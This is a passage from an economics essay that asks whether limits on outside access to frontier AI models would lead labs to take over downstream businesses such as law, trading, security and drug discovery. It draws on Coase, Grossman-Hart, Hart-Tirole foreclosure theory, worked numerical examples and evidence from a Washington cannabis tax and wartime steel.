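Klein and colleagues expected common ownership where hold-up could cause large losses. Newspapers generally own their presses because they need their pages printed the same night. Book publishers can wait and use printers anywhere in the country, so they generally don't own presses.

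An API customer can resemble either one. According to *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a customer is most locked in when it has designed its product around one model's features, its fine-tuning (extra training for a particular task) or the amount of text it can handle at once. Software that routes requests to several labs' models makes switching easier. Harvey has several suppliers, so it is closer to the book publisher. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) points out that a company that builds its own software with AI also exposes its business logic and source code to the provider, which would worry any company whose provider might become a competitor.

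In all these cases, the customer bears the risk. A lab can quickly switch its chips and general-purpose models to serving someone else, so it has little reason to buy a customer out of fear that the customer will exploit the lab's dependence to demand better terms.

A strict access limit could change that. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion on a biology model and may sell it only to a dozen vetted drug companies. When they negotiate, the lab has already spent the money, and the buyers know it can't sell to anyone else. They could push the price well below what the lab needs to recover its costs. The lab might then prefer to discover drugs itself, even though it may sell to all twelve companies. The effect of a limit therefore depends on how many buyers it permits, as well as how much it lets the lab sell.

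Another reason to keep work inside a firm, according to Williamson, is that managers can watch and discipline employees more easily than outside contractors. By this argument, a lab would be able to trust its own staff with a dangerous model more than its customers. Grossman and Hart (1986) were sceptical of this kind of argument in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*. They assumed that a company can audit an independent firm as thoroughly as a subsidiary if the contract allows it. Anthropic's rule of keeping prompts and outputs from its strongest models for 30 days is roughly this kind of contractual audit. Dismissing an employee is still easier than suing a customer, but labs can cut off API access within minutes, so the difference seems small.

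### What a lab loses by owning its customer

Grossman and Hart explained why firms don't merge with all their suppliers, despite the trouble with contracts, by looking at how ownership affects people's incentives. They defined ownership as the right to decide whatever contracts leave unsettled about an asset. For instance, if a publisher orders one print run and later wants another, the owner of the press decides whether to print it.

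The model has two firms and two periods. In the first period, each firm's manager makes an investment, such as effort or training, that a contract can't specify. In the second, someone has to make decisions about each firm's assets that nobody could have described in advance. The managers can bargain over these decisions, so they reach efficient ones and split the gain from agreeing. But whoever owns the assets can decide alone if the talks fail, and so gets the better deal.

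Each manager anticipates this when choosing how much to invest. Let B′ be the extra benefit, after costs, from investing slightly more. It depends on the investment a and on how well the later decisions suit that manager, which is φᶠ if the talks fail and φᵉ under the efficient agreement. The manager invests up to the point where

½ B′(a, φᶠ) + ½ B′(a, φᵉ) = 0.

The efficient investment depends only on φᵉ and satisfies B′(a, φᵉ) = 0. If one manager controls both firms, φᶠ is better for him than φᵉ, and he invests too much. For the manager who has lost control, φᶠ is worse than φᵉ, and he invests too little. Both results assume that the marginal return on investment is higher when the outcome is better for the investor. If the firms stay separate, both managers usually invest a moderate amount. Integration is therefore best when one side's investment matters much more than the other's, and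 separate ownership is best when both matter.

Suppose a lab buys a law firm. The lab invests in making its model better at legal work, and the lawyers invest in winning clients and getting to know their affairs. After the sale, the partners no longer decide which clients to take or what to charge them, so they have less reason to work hard for a client the lab may drop next year. The firm might lose clients even if the model becomes excellent at legal work.

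Grossman and Hart checked their theory against American insurance agents. Agents who owned their client lists brought in about 65% of premiums in property and casualty insurance, but only about 12% in life insurance. Property and casualty policies, such as car insurance, come up for renewal often, and good service from the agent helps keep the client. Life insurance customers tend to stay regardless. Agents therefore tended to own the list where their effort mattered more to keeping clients, and legal work looks more like car insurance in this respect.

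They also considered a client who buys a law firm with a single lawyer. Owning the firm may not help the client get special service, because only the lawyer can provide it.

This argument gets weaker as models do more of the work, because the lawyer's loss of motivation matters less when little depends on his effort. Grossman and Hart noted that one manager should control both firms if that manager can run both without losing efficiency. A lab whose model could do nearly everything in a law firm would be close to this case, although the lab would still need licences and clients.

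A lab that owns a customer also ties that customer to its own models. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a merger between a model developer and a company that adapts the model for users. The merged firm no longer charges itself a licence fee, so it uses and adapts the model more. But it is committed to that model even when a competitor's would be cheaper to adapt. Joint profit rises if experience with one model makes further work on it much cheaper, and can fall if that effect is weak. Harvey can move a task to whichever lab currently has the best model, but it probably couldn't if OpenAI owned it, and it would be worth less as a result.

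### A worked example

The following figures are invented, but they show how a limit could change a lab's choice. Suppose a model can create $10 billion of value in some industry over the life of the opportunity. The lab has three options:

- **Selling access** captures 30% of the value, or $3 billion. Customers keep the rest, because they can threaten to switch to another lab and can send easy work to cheaper models.
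- **Owning a business** captures half the value, or $5 billion, but the lab must spend $3 billion on entry (staff, licences, winning clients). It makes $2 billion.
- **A managed service** makes $2.2 billion.

Without a limit, the lab sells access. If a limit cuts its access sales by a fraction r, selling makes $3 billion × (1 − r). The managed service becomes the best option once r exceeds 1 − 2.2/3, or about 0.27. Owning the business makes more than selling access only when r is above one third, and it never makes more than the managed service.

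If the limit also bars managed services, the lab keeps selling until r reaches one third and then buys or builds a business. If the limit bars all commercial use inside the lab, owning a business is pointless, so the lab sells whatever it is still allowed to sell.

| Share of access sales destroyed | Profit from selling | Best option if only sales are limited | Best option if managed services are barred too | Best option if all internal commercial use is barred |
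|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $3.0bn | Sell | Sell | Sell |
| 20% | $2.4bn | Sell | Sell | Sell |
| 30% | $2.1bn | Managed service ($2.2bn) | Sell | Sell |
| 50% | $1.5bn | Managed service ($2.2bn) | Own ($2.0bn) | Sell |
| 100% | Nothing | Managed service ($2.2bn) | Own ($2.0bn) | Nothing to sell |

In the last column, the limit prevents a takeover, but it also ends all sales, so nobody in the industry gets any of the $10 billion.

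The result that owning never wins is fragile, because the managed service is ahead by only $0.2 billion. Owning would come out ahead if the limit also cut the service's profit by 10%, or if entry cost $2.7 billion instead of $3 billion. These numbers are therefore not good evidence that takeovers are impossible. The more robust lesson is that a rule aimed at access can cause a takeover by accidentally making managed services difficult, for example by requiring the lab to vet everyone who receives the model's work.

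The table also treats the options as all-or-nothing, which exaggerates the effect of mild limits. A lab could sell access to the customers it is allowed to serve and offer a managed service to the others. If the limit shut out customers worth 10% of sales, and the service earned 10% of the profit it would make from serving everyone, the lab would make $2.7 billion from access and $0.22 billion from the service. It would lose under 3% of its original profit and would have no reason to close its API.

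The comparison depends heavily on r, which measures lost revenue, not the number of excluded customers. If a law firm can't buy the restricted model but buys the lab's second-best one at a similar price, the lab loses almost no revenue. In December 2026, r is therefore probably close to zero for legal work, though it could be much higher for cybersecurity or biology.

Delays also count towards r. If a model stays ahead of its competitors for six months, a 13-day limit like those on GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon takes up about 7% of its useful life. Even if the lab sold nothing during those 13 days, r would be only about 0.07, far too low to change the decision in this example.

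A long temporary limit could have permanent effects, however, because the lab pays the entry cost only once. Suppose a lab expects a limit to last for years and spends $3 billion to enter the industry, but the government lifts the limit early. The lab will keep its business, because the business earns $5 billion and selling access would earn $3 billion. It may also not want to resume selling to the firms it now competes with, though whether it would gain by shutting them out is a separate calculation.

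### Is an edge worth more if nobody else has it?

So far, we have assumed that the model creates $10 billion of value no matter how many firms use it. Abramovitch argues that in some industries the total shrinks as more firms get access, which would make selling access much less attractive. His main example is trading. If one firm can interpret earnings reports better than everyone else, it can buy a share before the price rises. If a second firm has the same ability, the two bid against each other and both pay more. Together they make less money than one firm would have made alone, and they have to divide it.

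Trading is also a large industry. Abramovitch estimates its net trading revenue at around $200 billion a year and thinks AI companies' trading arms could come to dominate strategies that depend on reading news and earnings reports. A lab that traded for itself would keep all the profit instead of sharing it with an API customer.

Abramovitch says that an edge's total value is inversely proportional to the number of firms that have it. Taken literally, ten firms with the same edge would together make a tenth of what one firm could make alone, so each would make 1% of that amount. Profits fall more slowly in the simplest textbook model of competition between a few producers (Cournot competition with identical firms and a straight demand curve), where two firms together earn 89% of a monopolist's profit and ten earn 33%. Even on the Cournot figures, a lab with a real trading edge would be foolish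 to sell it to ten firms.

The lab could instead sell access to a single trading firm. An exclusive contract would keep competitors from getting the same edge, and an established firm already has the capital, exchange connections and risk controls. The lab could auction the contract and keep much of the profit. Arrow's paradox would complicate the sale a little, because bidders would want to test the model first, and testing it on old data proves little if its training data covers what happened next. A short trial with real money would be a better test. Abramovitch allows for partnerships with outside firms as well as in-house businesses. The argument supports exclusivity, and owning a trading firm is only one way to get it.

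Outside trading, an obvious objection is that a lab can collect much of the value of its model by selling tokens, without running the businesses that use it. Shopping centre owners lease units to shops, and airports lease space to coffee chains. They could run the shops themselves and keep all the profit, but they mostly don't, because the tenants are better at retail and the owner can collect much of the value of a good location as rent. A lab even has an advantage over these landlords, because it can rent the same model to every law firm in the country, while they can lease each unit to only one shop.

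The reply is that coffee shops have thin margins, so a landlord gives up little by not running them, while somebody who finds a way to beat the stock market shouldn't lease it out. This is fair, but it limits the argument to businesses where the model itself produces most of the profit and each user's gain comes at the expense of the others. A good merger agreement is just as useful to a client when another client has one too. If every law firm had the model, competition would make firms pass much of the benefit on to clients, but the lab could still charge each firm for the tokens it uses.

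In a more ambitious version of the argument, labs act as start-up incubators. An ordinary incubator gives new companies money and advice, and its growth depends on finding good founders. If models could do all the important jobs in a company, including the founder's, a lab could create as many companies as its chips would support. It would keep its best models for these companies, which would also reduce the risks of misuse and copying. Grossman and Hart's objection to integration would mostly disappear, since the companies would have few people whose motivation could suffer.

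Incubators would compete with each other, though. Labs with similar models, trained on similar data, might well have the same business ideas. Their hedge funds would make many of the same trades and compete away much of the profit. Keeping a model from customers doesn't give a lab an exclusive advantage if two other labs have similar models. If competitors can catch up in six to twelve months, which is Abramovitch's own estimate for open-source developers, a lab would have to earn back its entry costs within that time or turn its lead into a more lasting advantage.

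A lab could use drug discovery to turn a short lead in AI into lasting profit. If it finds a promising molecule six months before anyone else, it can patent the molecule, and the patent will last for years after the model is obsolete. Security limits on outsiders' use of AI for biology would lengthen the lab's lead, and a patent would let it profit from that lead without showing anyone the model. The lab could then sell the patented molecule to an existing drug company, which would run the clinical trials and market the drug, so the lab wouldn't have to become a drug company itself.

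## Check whether the lab gains by shutting out rivals

A lab that opens its own legal services business competes with firms that rent its model. It could cut those firms off, or serve them so badly that their clients leave. Economists call this foreclosure, and it is profitable less often than one might expect.

### Why a monopolist may gain nothing

Suppose clients will pay 100 for a finished contract. Producing one requires the lab's model, which costs almost nothing to run, and 20 in other costs such as staff and rent. If no other model can do the work, the lab can charge law firms 80 per contract, and the firms break even when they sell at 100.

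If the lab instead buys a law firm and cuts off the others, it sells the contract for 100, pays the 20 in other costs and makes 80, the same as before. If its firm were less efficient than the others, with other costs of 35, it would make only 65. Lawyers and economists of the Chicago school concluded that a chain of businesses contains only one monopoly profit, so a monopolist has no reason to take over its customers unless it can run them better.

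The argument fails if something stops the lab from charging 80. Suppose a regulator caps the price at 30. The law firms' costs fall to 50, competition lowers the price of a contract to 50, and the lab makes 30. Buying a law firm doesn't help by itself, because the lab's firm also has to sell at 50. But if the lab buys a firm and then cuts off the others, the price returns to 100 and the lab makes 80. Even with the inefficient firm, the lab makes 65, which is more than the 30 it makes by selling access.

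If the rule bans sales altogether, the lab doesn't need to cut anyone off. It earns nothing from sales but can earn up to 80 by owning a law firm. Even a firm with other costs of 90 would still be worth owning.

William Baxter, who ran the US Justice Department's antitrust division when it broke up the telephone company AT&T, argued that a regulated monopoly that can't charge the full price for its product has a motive to monopolise a related, unregulated business and collect the missing profit there. None of the AI limits of 2025 and 2026 capped a price, so the ban is the more relevant half of the example. The 80 is an upper limit, though, because it assumes that nobody else has a model that can draft the contract.

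### Owning a customer as a promise to sell less

The Chicago argument also assumes that a monopolist can earn the full monopoly profit when it sells to several competing firms. Hart and Tirole showed in *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure* (1990) that it often can't.

Suppose a lab has the only model that can run a certain kind of security scan, and two security companies want to sell the scans. The market price is 100 minus the number of scans sold, and each scan costs the lab 20 to supply. Profit is highest at 40 scans, which sell at 60 each and earn 1,600 after costs. But no company will pay 1,600 for the right to sell 40 scans, because once it has paid, the lab can make a little more by secretly supplying the other company too, which lowers the price and leaves the first company with a loss.

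Both companies foresee this and offer the lab less. The lab supplies about 27 scans to each, the price falls to 47, and the lab makes 1,422. With ten customers instead of two, it would make a third of the 1,600.

If the lab buys one of the companies, it stops wanting to supply the other, since every scan it sells to the outsider now lowers its own company's profit. It supplies 40 scans and makes the 1,600. Ownership works as a believable promise to restrict supply. An exclusive contract could in theory do the same, but Hart and Tirole doubt it would work well. The buyer can't easily check whom else the supplier serves, other customers may resell the product, and courts dislike exclusive deals that shut out competitors.

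An access limit could itself serve as the promise. If a public rule lets the lab sell its model to only one security company, that company knows that the lab can't quietly supply a second. It can safely pay close to 1,600, and the lab has no need to buy it. A strict limit can therefore remove one motive for integration while strengthening others. (With only one permitted buyer, of course, the buyer may bargain hard.)

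All of this depends on the lab having a lead. Suppose a second lab can supply the same scan, but at a cost of 32 instead of 20. In this example, the higher cost can also stand for a worse model. If the first lab buys a security company, it still supplies the outsider, because otherwise the second lab would, but it supplies less than before. The price rises from 47 to 51, the combined profit of the lab and its new subsidiary rises from 995 to 1,164, and the outsider's profit falls from 427 to 348. If the second lab's cost is also 20, the merger changes none of these numbers, so the first lab pays the costs of merging and gains nothing.

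Hart and Tirole describe two other motives for a supplier to buy a customer. The first, which applies even when the suppliers are equally good, is to stop the customer from buying elsewhere. A lab that owned Harvey could stop it from sending work to other labs. The second motive arises when supplies are short, because the owner can supply its own subsidiary first. A lab without enough chips would be in this position. Neither kind of merger raises prices at first, but either can push another firm out of the market, and then prices may rise. When supplies are short, a second lab might buy the threatened customer to keep it in business, so one takeover could lead to another.

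*Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* (Whinston, 1989) found another exception to the Chicago argument. A monopolist can gain by selling its product only together with a second one if the second market has just a few sellers, because this takes sales from competitors there. For example, a lab could make its restricted cybersecurity model available only to buyers of its own scanning software. It could do this without a ban on sales or an acquisition.

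A lab might also cut off a customer that could become a competitor. Cursor, which trains its own models, is an obvious candidate. The lab would lose revenue now to protect its position later. The contract example leaves this out because it assumes the lab's monopoly is safe.

### Giving competitors worse service

A lab can also keep selling to its competitors but give them slower responses, less reliable service or fewer features. *The Inference Bottleneck* models this choice. One lab runs its own app and sells API access to independent developers with competing apps. It first sets the price and quality of access, and the developers then decide whether to enter the market. Consumers choose an app by its quality and price. The lab gives the developers worse service than it gives its own app if

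α × m × S × [(1 − S) + s] > p × ρ × η / q.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| α | Share of an app's quality that depends on the lab's service, with the rest coming from the developer's own work | 0.7 |
| m | The lab's profit margin on its own app | 0.5 |
| S | Market share of the lab's app | 0.3 |
| s | Market share of each competing app | 0.05 |
| p | Price of access to the model | 0.15 |
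| ρ | Probability that a developer enters | 0.5 |
| η | Percentage increase in that probability when service improves by 1% | 0.5 |
| q | Quality of the service that developers get, from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |

The left side measures what the lab's app gains from a difference in quality, and the right side measures the access revenue the lab loses when poor service keeps developers away. With these values, the gain is 0.079 and the loss is 0.075, so the lab favours its own app. If the app's market share were 10%, the gain would be only 0.033 and the lab would have no reason to favour it. The lab starts to favour its app at a share of about 28%.

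Of the 0.079, about 0.074 is the benefit of making the lab's own app better. Only about 0.005 comes from making competing apps worse, far less than the 0.075 in lost access revenue. The lab therefore still wants its customers to have good service, but it wants slightly better service for itself. If the lab's costs make 0.5 the best quality to offer developers, it gives its own app about 0.53, a gap too small to put Cursor out of business.

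An access limit could make discrimination more attractive by reducing what the lab earns from access. If vetting used up half of p, for example, the loss would fall to 0.0375, and the lab would start to favour its own app at a market share of about 11% instead of 28%.

The inputs are very uncertain. *The Inference Bottleneck* treats α and η as judgements and tries values of η from 0.2 to 0.8. Varying η within that range is enough to reverse the answer in both examples. At 0.8 the loss is 0.12, so even the lab with a 30% share has no reason to discriminate. At 0.2 the loss is 0.03, so even the lab with a 10% share has a reason to.

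Estimates of market share also differ. The CB Insights figures quoted earlier give Claude Code a bit under a quarter of the market for coding tools, while *The Inference Bottleneck* uses 54%, from press reports citing Anthropic. Given the other values in the table, Anthropic has a reason to favour Claude Code at a 54% share but not at the lower one.

Some of the paper's results don't follow from its formula. The paper reports a gap of 0.27 between the service Google gives itself and the service it gives others. With the paper's own settings for Google, the formula can't produce a gap above 0.16, even if poor service cost Google no access revenue. So the ranking of labs, with Google at the top, must come from something besides the formula.

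The model also assumes that the lab already owns an app, so it can't show whether a limit would lead the lab to acquire one. It includes only one lab, so developers who would leave for another lab appear only as part of η, which should be high when several labs sell similar AI models.

In an extension of the model, where developers can't leave easily, the lab gives them good service while they build their products around its AI model, then lets the service deteriorate until staying is only just better than paying to switch. This would be hard to prove from outside, because an ordinary shortage of chips would look much the same to customers. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, for example, developers complained that Opus 4.6 had got worse, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved computing power to Mythos. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately.

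### Keeping the best model for a few

A restricted tier, such as the one Anthropic created with Project Glasswing, gives outsiders a weaker model instead of slower service. *The Inference Bottleneck* measures this restriction with two numbers. The capability gap, τ, is the difference in capability between the best model and the generally available one, divided by the best model's capability. The exclusion rate, κ, is the share of paying customers who can't use the best model. The paper concludes that raising either number increases the lab's gain from shutting out rivals, as long as the other number is above zero.

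For Mythos Preview in cybersecurity, the paper puts τ at 0.25 to 0.40 and κ at 0.95. Their product is 0.24 to 0.38, above the 0.2 threshold at which the paper proposes that regulators take an interest. For Opus 4.7, which every paying customer could use, τ and κ were both zero.

The result is weaker than it sounds because the proof more or less assumes that a lab gains more by winning business from excluded firms than it loses by not selling to them, which is the main thing the lab would need to work out. The exclusion rate, κ, also counts organizations that don't compete with the lab, such as a hospital without Mythos. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks do compete with Anthropic's security scanner, and both had Mythos from the start, so κ would be much lower in this case if it counted only the lab's competitors, weighted by size.

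The paper also claims that the lab keeps its advantage for as long as it withholds the model, but this holds only if no other lab releases a comparable one. The paper acknowledges that a restricted tier that is profitable for the lab may still be good for everyone else if it prevents enough harm.

### What the merged firm gives up

Excluding a competitor does a lab little good if it also damages the lab's own business. In the merger analysis by Xu and colleagues, the merged firm saves the licence fee but can't switch to another lab's model, and the loss can be large. In the first of the two periods they consider, a software company adapts the only model available. In the second, a new lab offers another model, which an independent company can adapt cheaply because it can reuse public tools and documentation from the first.

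At the settings Xu and colleagues use to illustrate this, their formulas give the lab and the software company a combined profit of about 43 if they stay separate and 31 if they merge. This assumes that experience with one model doesn't help the company adapt it further. Merging raises their combined profit in the first period but lowers it by more in the second. For the merger to break even, experience from the first period would have to cut the cost of further adaptation by around 44%.

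I doubt many makers of legal or accounting tools have that much experience tied to one model, but the maker of a coding tool tuned for years to Claude's behavior might.

The merged firm could avoid much of the loss by continuing to use other labs' models where they are better. Xu and colleagues find that this reduces the harm from integration and increases any benefit. But the other labs have to agree. OpenAI moved to end its contract with Cursor within two weeks of SpaceX completing its purchase of the company, so a lab that buys a software company to gain its customers may lose some of the best models in that company's product.

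### Does any lab have a bottleneck?

Foreclosure works best when the lab controls a bottleneck, an input that other firms can't replace at a similar price and quality. OpenAI came close to having one in 2023, when GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. But Korinek and Vipra (2024) report in *Concentrating Intelligence* that by November 2024, 16 labs had models that outperformed the original GPT-4. They calculated from a leaderboard where users compared pairs of answers that OpenAI's best model would beat the best one from fourth-placed Anthropic only 58% of the time. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

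Business use in 2026 was still concentrated in a few labs. *The Inference Bottleneck* gives Anthropic 32% of business API use, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%. But a customer of any of the three had two large alternatives. By mid-October, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon were all on general sale. Alex Kantrowitz of Big Technology expects as many as five, six or seven labs at the top. He includes Chinese developers of open-weight models, as well as Google, Meta and SpaceX, which can afford to compete without quick profits.

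Open-weight models are harder to shut off, since anyone who has the file can keep running it. Xu and colleagues cite a July 2026 evaluation by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis that ranked Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, third on its index, comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Anthropic and OpenAI had by then released stronger models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so a firm that lost all access to American labs could still have used a model about one release behind theirs.

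Developers do build on such models. By August 2026 they had published more than 150,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Many of these are probably experiments, so the count is a poor measure of how many businesses depend on the models. But it does mean that a company forced to switch would find plenty of tools and experience to draw on.

Cybersecurity came closest to having a real bottleneck. In April 2026, *The Inference Bottleneck* described Mythos as having a near-monopoly on the hardest cyber tests. OpenAI then restricted GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and Google restricted Argon in September, in part over similar concerns. If those restrictions indicate what the models could do, Anthropic's lead lasted between two and a half and six months. That is long enough to win some customers from a start-up but probably too short to take over the security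 industry.

Leads may not always close this quickly. Korinek and Vipra point out that a lab with better models for its own research can build the next model faster, which could widen its lead with each model. The rising cost of training could also reduce the number of labs that can keep up. One remedy Korinek and Vipra suggest is giving outsiders quick access to the leading labs' best tools. An access limit that exempts the lab's own research does the opposite, so it could help create a bottleneck where none exists today.

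### Is a narrow lead worth hoarding?

Kantrowitz's case for hoarding requires only a narrow lead, not a bottleneck, and he thought OpenAI and Anthropic had such a lead in 2026. He expects most AI profits to go to whoever builds the best products and whoever owns the computing power to run them. Established software companies are vulnerable because their products are old and their organisations are slow. But if every company can buy the best models, a lab has to compete with all of them.

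The contract example shows a problem with this. Suppose other labs' models can produce a contract worth 97 to the client, and competition has driven the price of using them almost to zero. Law firms with those models sell the contract at 20, so the client gains 77. The leading lab's law firm must leave the client at least as well off, so it can charge no more than 23 for a contract worth 100, and it makes 3. But the lab could also make about 3 by selling access, because that is how much more its model is worth to a law firm. When a lab's lead is too small for it to charge much for access, the lab usually can't make much by running its own business either.

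This has two exceptions. First, if customers compete away the benefit of a better model, as in Hart and Tirole's example or in trading, the lab can't collect the model's full value from them. Second, selling the model may shorten the lab's lead, because competitors can distil it. If the lead would last a year if the lab hoarded the model but only six months if it sold it, hoarding could be worth more even though the lab would earn the same each month either way. Kantrowitz's argument is strongest where one of these conditions holds.

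His examples don't depend on keeping models from rivals. Claude Code became a large business while running on models that Anthropic also sold through its API, and the same is true of much of what OpenAI offers in ChatGPT and Codex. If a lab can win customers with a model its competitors can also buy, it has little reason to give up its API revenue.

### One lab's limit or everybody's

A limit that applies to one lab mostly helps the others. When the government's June 2026 directive took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, Anthropic's customers could still buy models from OpenAI and Google. If Anthropic had owned a law firm with exclusive use of Fable 5, the firm's rivals would have had nearly equal models, so its advantage would have been something like the 3 in the example. Anthropic would also have lost API sales, some of them permanently.

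A limit on every leading lab is more dangerous for independent firms, because they can't avoid it by switching suppliers. If it leaves outsiders with a model that produces a contract worth only 85, a lab-owned law firm can charge up to 35 and make 15, five times as much as before. The lab also has less to lose, since it can't sell the better model anyway. The current market comes closest to Baxter's argument in this case.

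A lab gains even less if other labs enter the same industry. Two lab-owned firms with equally good models would undercut each other, and the 15 would go mostly to clients. Independent law firms could still lose their business to several labs instead of one. A limit on outside access to all labs' models could therefore lead labs to take over an industry without giving any of them a monopoly.

How far outside companies fall behind the labs depends on which models they can still use. An American rule wouldn't stop them from downloading Kimi K3, so Chinese open-weight models would cap the labs' advantage. Companies that can't use Chinese models for legal or security reasons would have to use older American ones, and a lab-owned competitor would have a larger advantage over them.

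Labs' separate limits can shut out the same customers even if nobody plans it. Anthropic and Google each run a programme for vetted security customers, and each puts cyber safeguards on the model it sells to everyone else. A security start-up that fails one lab's vetting may well fail the other's for the same reasons. By contrast, a law firm that Anthropic turned away could go to OpenAI.

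## Test the prediction on industries built around controlled inputs

The earlier examples used invented prices for contracts and security scans. In other industries, companies have also owned a valuable input they couldn't freely sell, and in a few of these, economists have measured whether the owners expanded into the businesses that use it. The results are mixed, and the cleanest evidence comes from a cannabis tax.

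### What integrated firms do with their inputs

*Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries* (Lafontaine and Slade, 2007) reviews some 25 years of research into which transactions firms bring in-house and how this affects prices, output and investment. Lafontaine and Slade note that transactions inside firms in the United States are worth about as much as those in markets. A lab that runs a few businesses of its own is therefore not unusual, so the question is whether limiting outside access to its models makes it run more.

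Companies often buy a customer for reasons other than supplying it. Atalay, Hortaçsu and Syverson (2014), in *Vertical Integration and Input Flows*, examined companies that make physical goods and own successive stages of production. Roughly half of the upstream plants reported no shipments to downstream plants in the same company. Atalay and colleagues propose that common ownership helps a company share intangible inputs, such as management know-how.

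This suggests that companies seldom buy their customers just to hoard a material. It is less reassuring about AI, because a model is intangible, and a lab that can't sell its model could still share it with every business it owns.

Integration also seems to hurt competitors less than the foreclosure examples might suggest. Cement is the main purchased ingredient of concrete, and many companies make both. Hortaçsu and Syverson, in *Cementing Relationships*, followed cement and concrete plants over several decades and found little evidence that foreclosure mattered much. As markets became more integrated, prices fell, output rose and new firms kept entering at the same rate. The pattern fits a simpler explanation, that more productive companies are the ones that integrate. Anyone could buy cement, though, so the study doesn't show what happens when a rule restricts sales.

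### A tax on selling to another firm

Washington State's legal cannabis market opened in July 2014 with such a rule. Growers raise the plants, manufacturers dry, trim and package them, and shops sell the result. The state took 25% of revenue at every stage, but a company that both grew and manufactured paid no tax when it moved plants between the two operations.

Suppose a grower needs $3 a gram after tax to stay in business, and has to charge $4 to get it. An independent manufacturer then pays $4 for what a competitor that grows its own gets for $3. This is almost exactly Coase's example of a sales tax that a mill avoids by baking its own bread.

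On 1 July 2015, the state abolished the tax on growers and manufacturers and raised the retail sales tax to 37%. The legislature had passed the bill four days earlier, so firms had little time to prepare. *Vertical Integration and Production Inefficiency* (Hansen, Miller and Weber, 2021) compares the weeks before and after the change, using state records that track every legal plant from seed to sale.

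Before the tax change, manufacturers grew about 94% of their product themselves. That share fell by 4.6 percentage points after they finished with the plants already in processing. Companies that entered the market later were another 7.5 points less integrated than older ones, which brings the long-run effect to about 12 points. Hansen and colleagues repeated the short-run calculation for the following July, when no tax had changed, and found an effect of about zero.

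The tax pushed firms to integrate, as Coase expected, but it explains only about 12 of the 94 percentage points. Companies that opened after the tax ended still grew over 85% of what they sold, so most of the integration had other causes. Someone who looked only at the 94% would have greatly overestimated the tax's effect. The same mistake is easy to make with AI labs that were already moving downstream before anyone limited access.

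The tax also reduced output. Indoor growers planted about 23% more once it ended, and nearly all of the increase came from growers who then sold plants to other manufacturers. Until then, a grower could produce only as much as its own drying rooms could handle. Some growers had complained that they never wanted to buy manufacturing equipment but couldn't afford not to. The smallest manufacturers, which had little or no growing space, gained the most, and their sales rose by about 80%. In AI, the equivalent companies are software companies that have customers but no model of their own.

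The tax lasted only a year, but companies that had already paid for both halves of the business kept using both after it ended. A year later, the gap between them and the newcomers was as wide as ever. This supports the earlier argument that a temporary limit can have permanent effects if it lasts long enough for firms to pay the cost of entry. The timing probably mattered too, because the market was new and every firm was deciding what to build while the tax applied. Many industries are at a similar stage with AI. A 13-day limit would be too short for companies to start entering a new industry, but a year-long one might be long enough.

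The comparison with AI is imperfect. The tax made a sale a third more expensive without forbidding it, so an outright ban should push companies harder to bring work in-house. But growing and drying cannabis are closely related, and one company could hold both licences. Expanding would be much harder for a lab that wanted to practise law or run clinical trials. Most of the cannabis companies also did both jobs already, so the study mainly measures how much work they shifted in-house, and provides less evidence about how many firms entered a new business.

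Each stage had many competitors, so nobody could gain much by shutting out rivals. That makes this case a good test of Coase's effect on its own. It provides no evidence about foreclosure, or about whether growers would have taken over the shops, which the state didn't let them own.

### Start-ups with an idea they can't protect

A lab that worries about distillation has the problem Arrow described, in which selling an idea helps the buyer copy it. Small technology companies have long faced the same problem when they offer inventions to larger ones. *When Does Start-Up Innovation Spur the Gale of Creative Destruction?* (Gans, Hsu and Stern, 2002) examines when such companies sell to established firms and when they compete with them.

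The survey covered the companies behind 118 projects in biotechnology, software, electronics, machinery and instruments. About half had venture capital and the rest had federal research grants. More than a third counted as cooperating because they earned their money from licences or had sold themselves to another firm.

Holding at least one patent on the technology made the biggest difference, raising a company's estimated chance of cooperating by 23 percentage points. The chance was also about 18 points higher when a company seemed likely to find it costly to get its own factories, distribution or brand. More than 55% of companies with a patent and poor access to those assets cooperated, compared with fewer than 15% of companies with no patent and easy access.

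The measure of access to assets is shaky. Executives rated how important it was to control the assets, and the study took a low rating as a sign that the company couldn't get them. A low rating might equally mean that the company didn't need them.

If the findings carry over to AI, distillation gives a lab a reason to compete with its customers, because it leaves the lab in the position of an inventor with no patent. But competing would require licences, clients and people who know the field, which is a reason to keep selling to those customers instead. Both reasons apply in legal services, and it isn't obvious which is stronger.

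Drug discovery is a clearer case. A lab could patent a molecule, and clinical trials are expensive, so both findings favour a deal with a drug company. Biotechnology developed that way, with newcomers making many of the discoveries and established firms selling the resulting drugs. By 1997, more than half of new American drug approvals drew at least partly on biotechnology, yet none of the ten largest independent drug companies had started as a biotechnology firm. In disk drives, by contrast, newcomers pioneered each new size of drive, and no company that led the market in one generation still led it in the next.

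Finding and negotiating with a partner costs money, and venture capitalists can help by making introductions. Companies with venture capital backing cooperated more often, by about 17 points. This result is the closest to an access limit, because a lab that must vet its customers also has to put more effort into arranging each sale. But it is the weakest of the three results, since the effect was no longer statistically significant once Gans and colleagues controlled for factors such as company size.

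The companies in the survey were also much smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI, with about 25 employees on average when their projects began. A company of that size often sells itself because it can't afford the alternatives, while a frontier lab would more likely be the buyer.

### Steel under wartime controls

Stigler's account of American steel firms merging to get around wartime price controls is the closest historical parallel to the worry about AI. It would be strong evidence if we knew how often this happened, but Stigler didn't count the mergers or give figures for how much steel moved in-house.

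Steelmakers also had other reasons to expand. By 1951, United States Steel was mining its own ore, running its own ships and railways, and making barrels, oil-field equipment and houses. Without dates for each step, we can't attribute the move into houses to price controls. The case makes the mechanism believable but provides little evidence of how large its effect was.

Stigler also thought that almost every raw-material cartel had trouble with customers who wanted to produce the material themselves, as the German coal cartel did. If AI customers behave the same way, an access limit could lead them to build their own models, which would create more integrated firms even if no lab entered a new industry.

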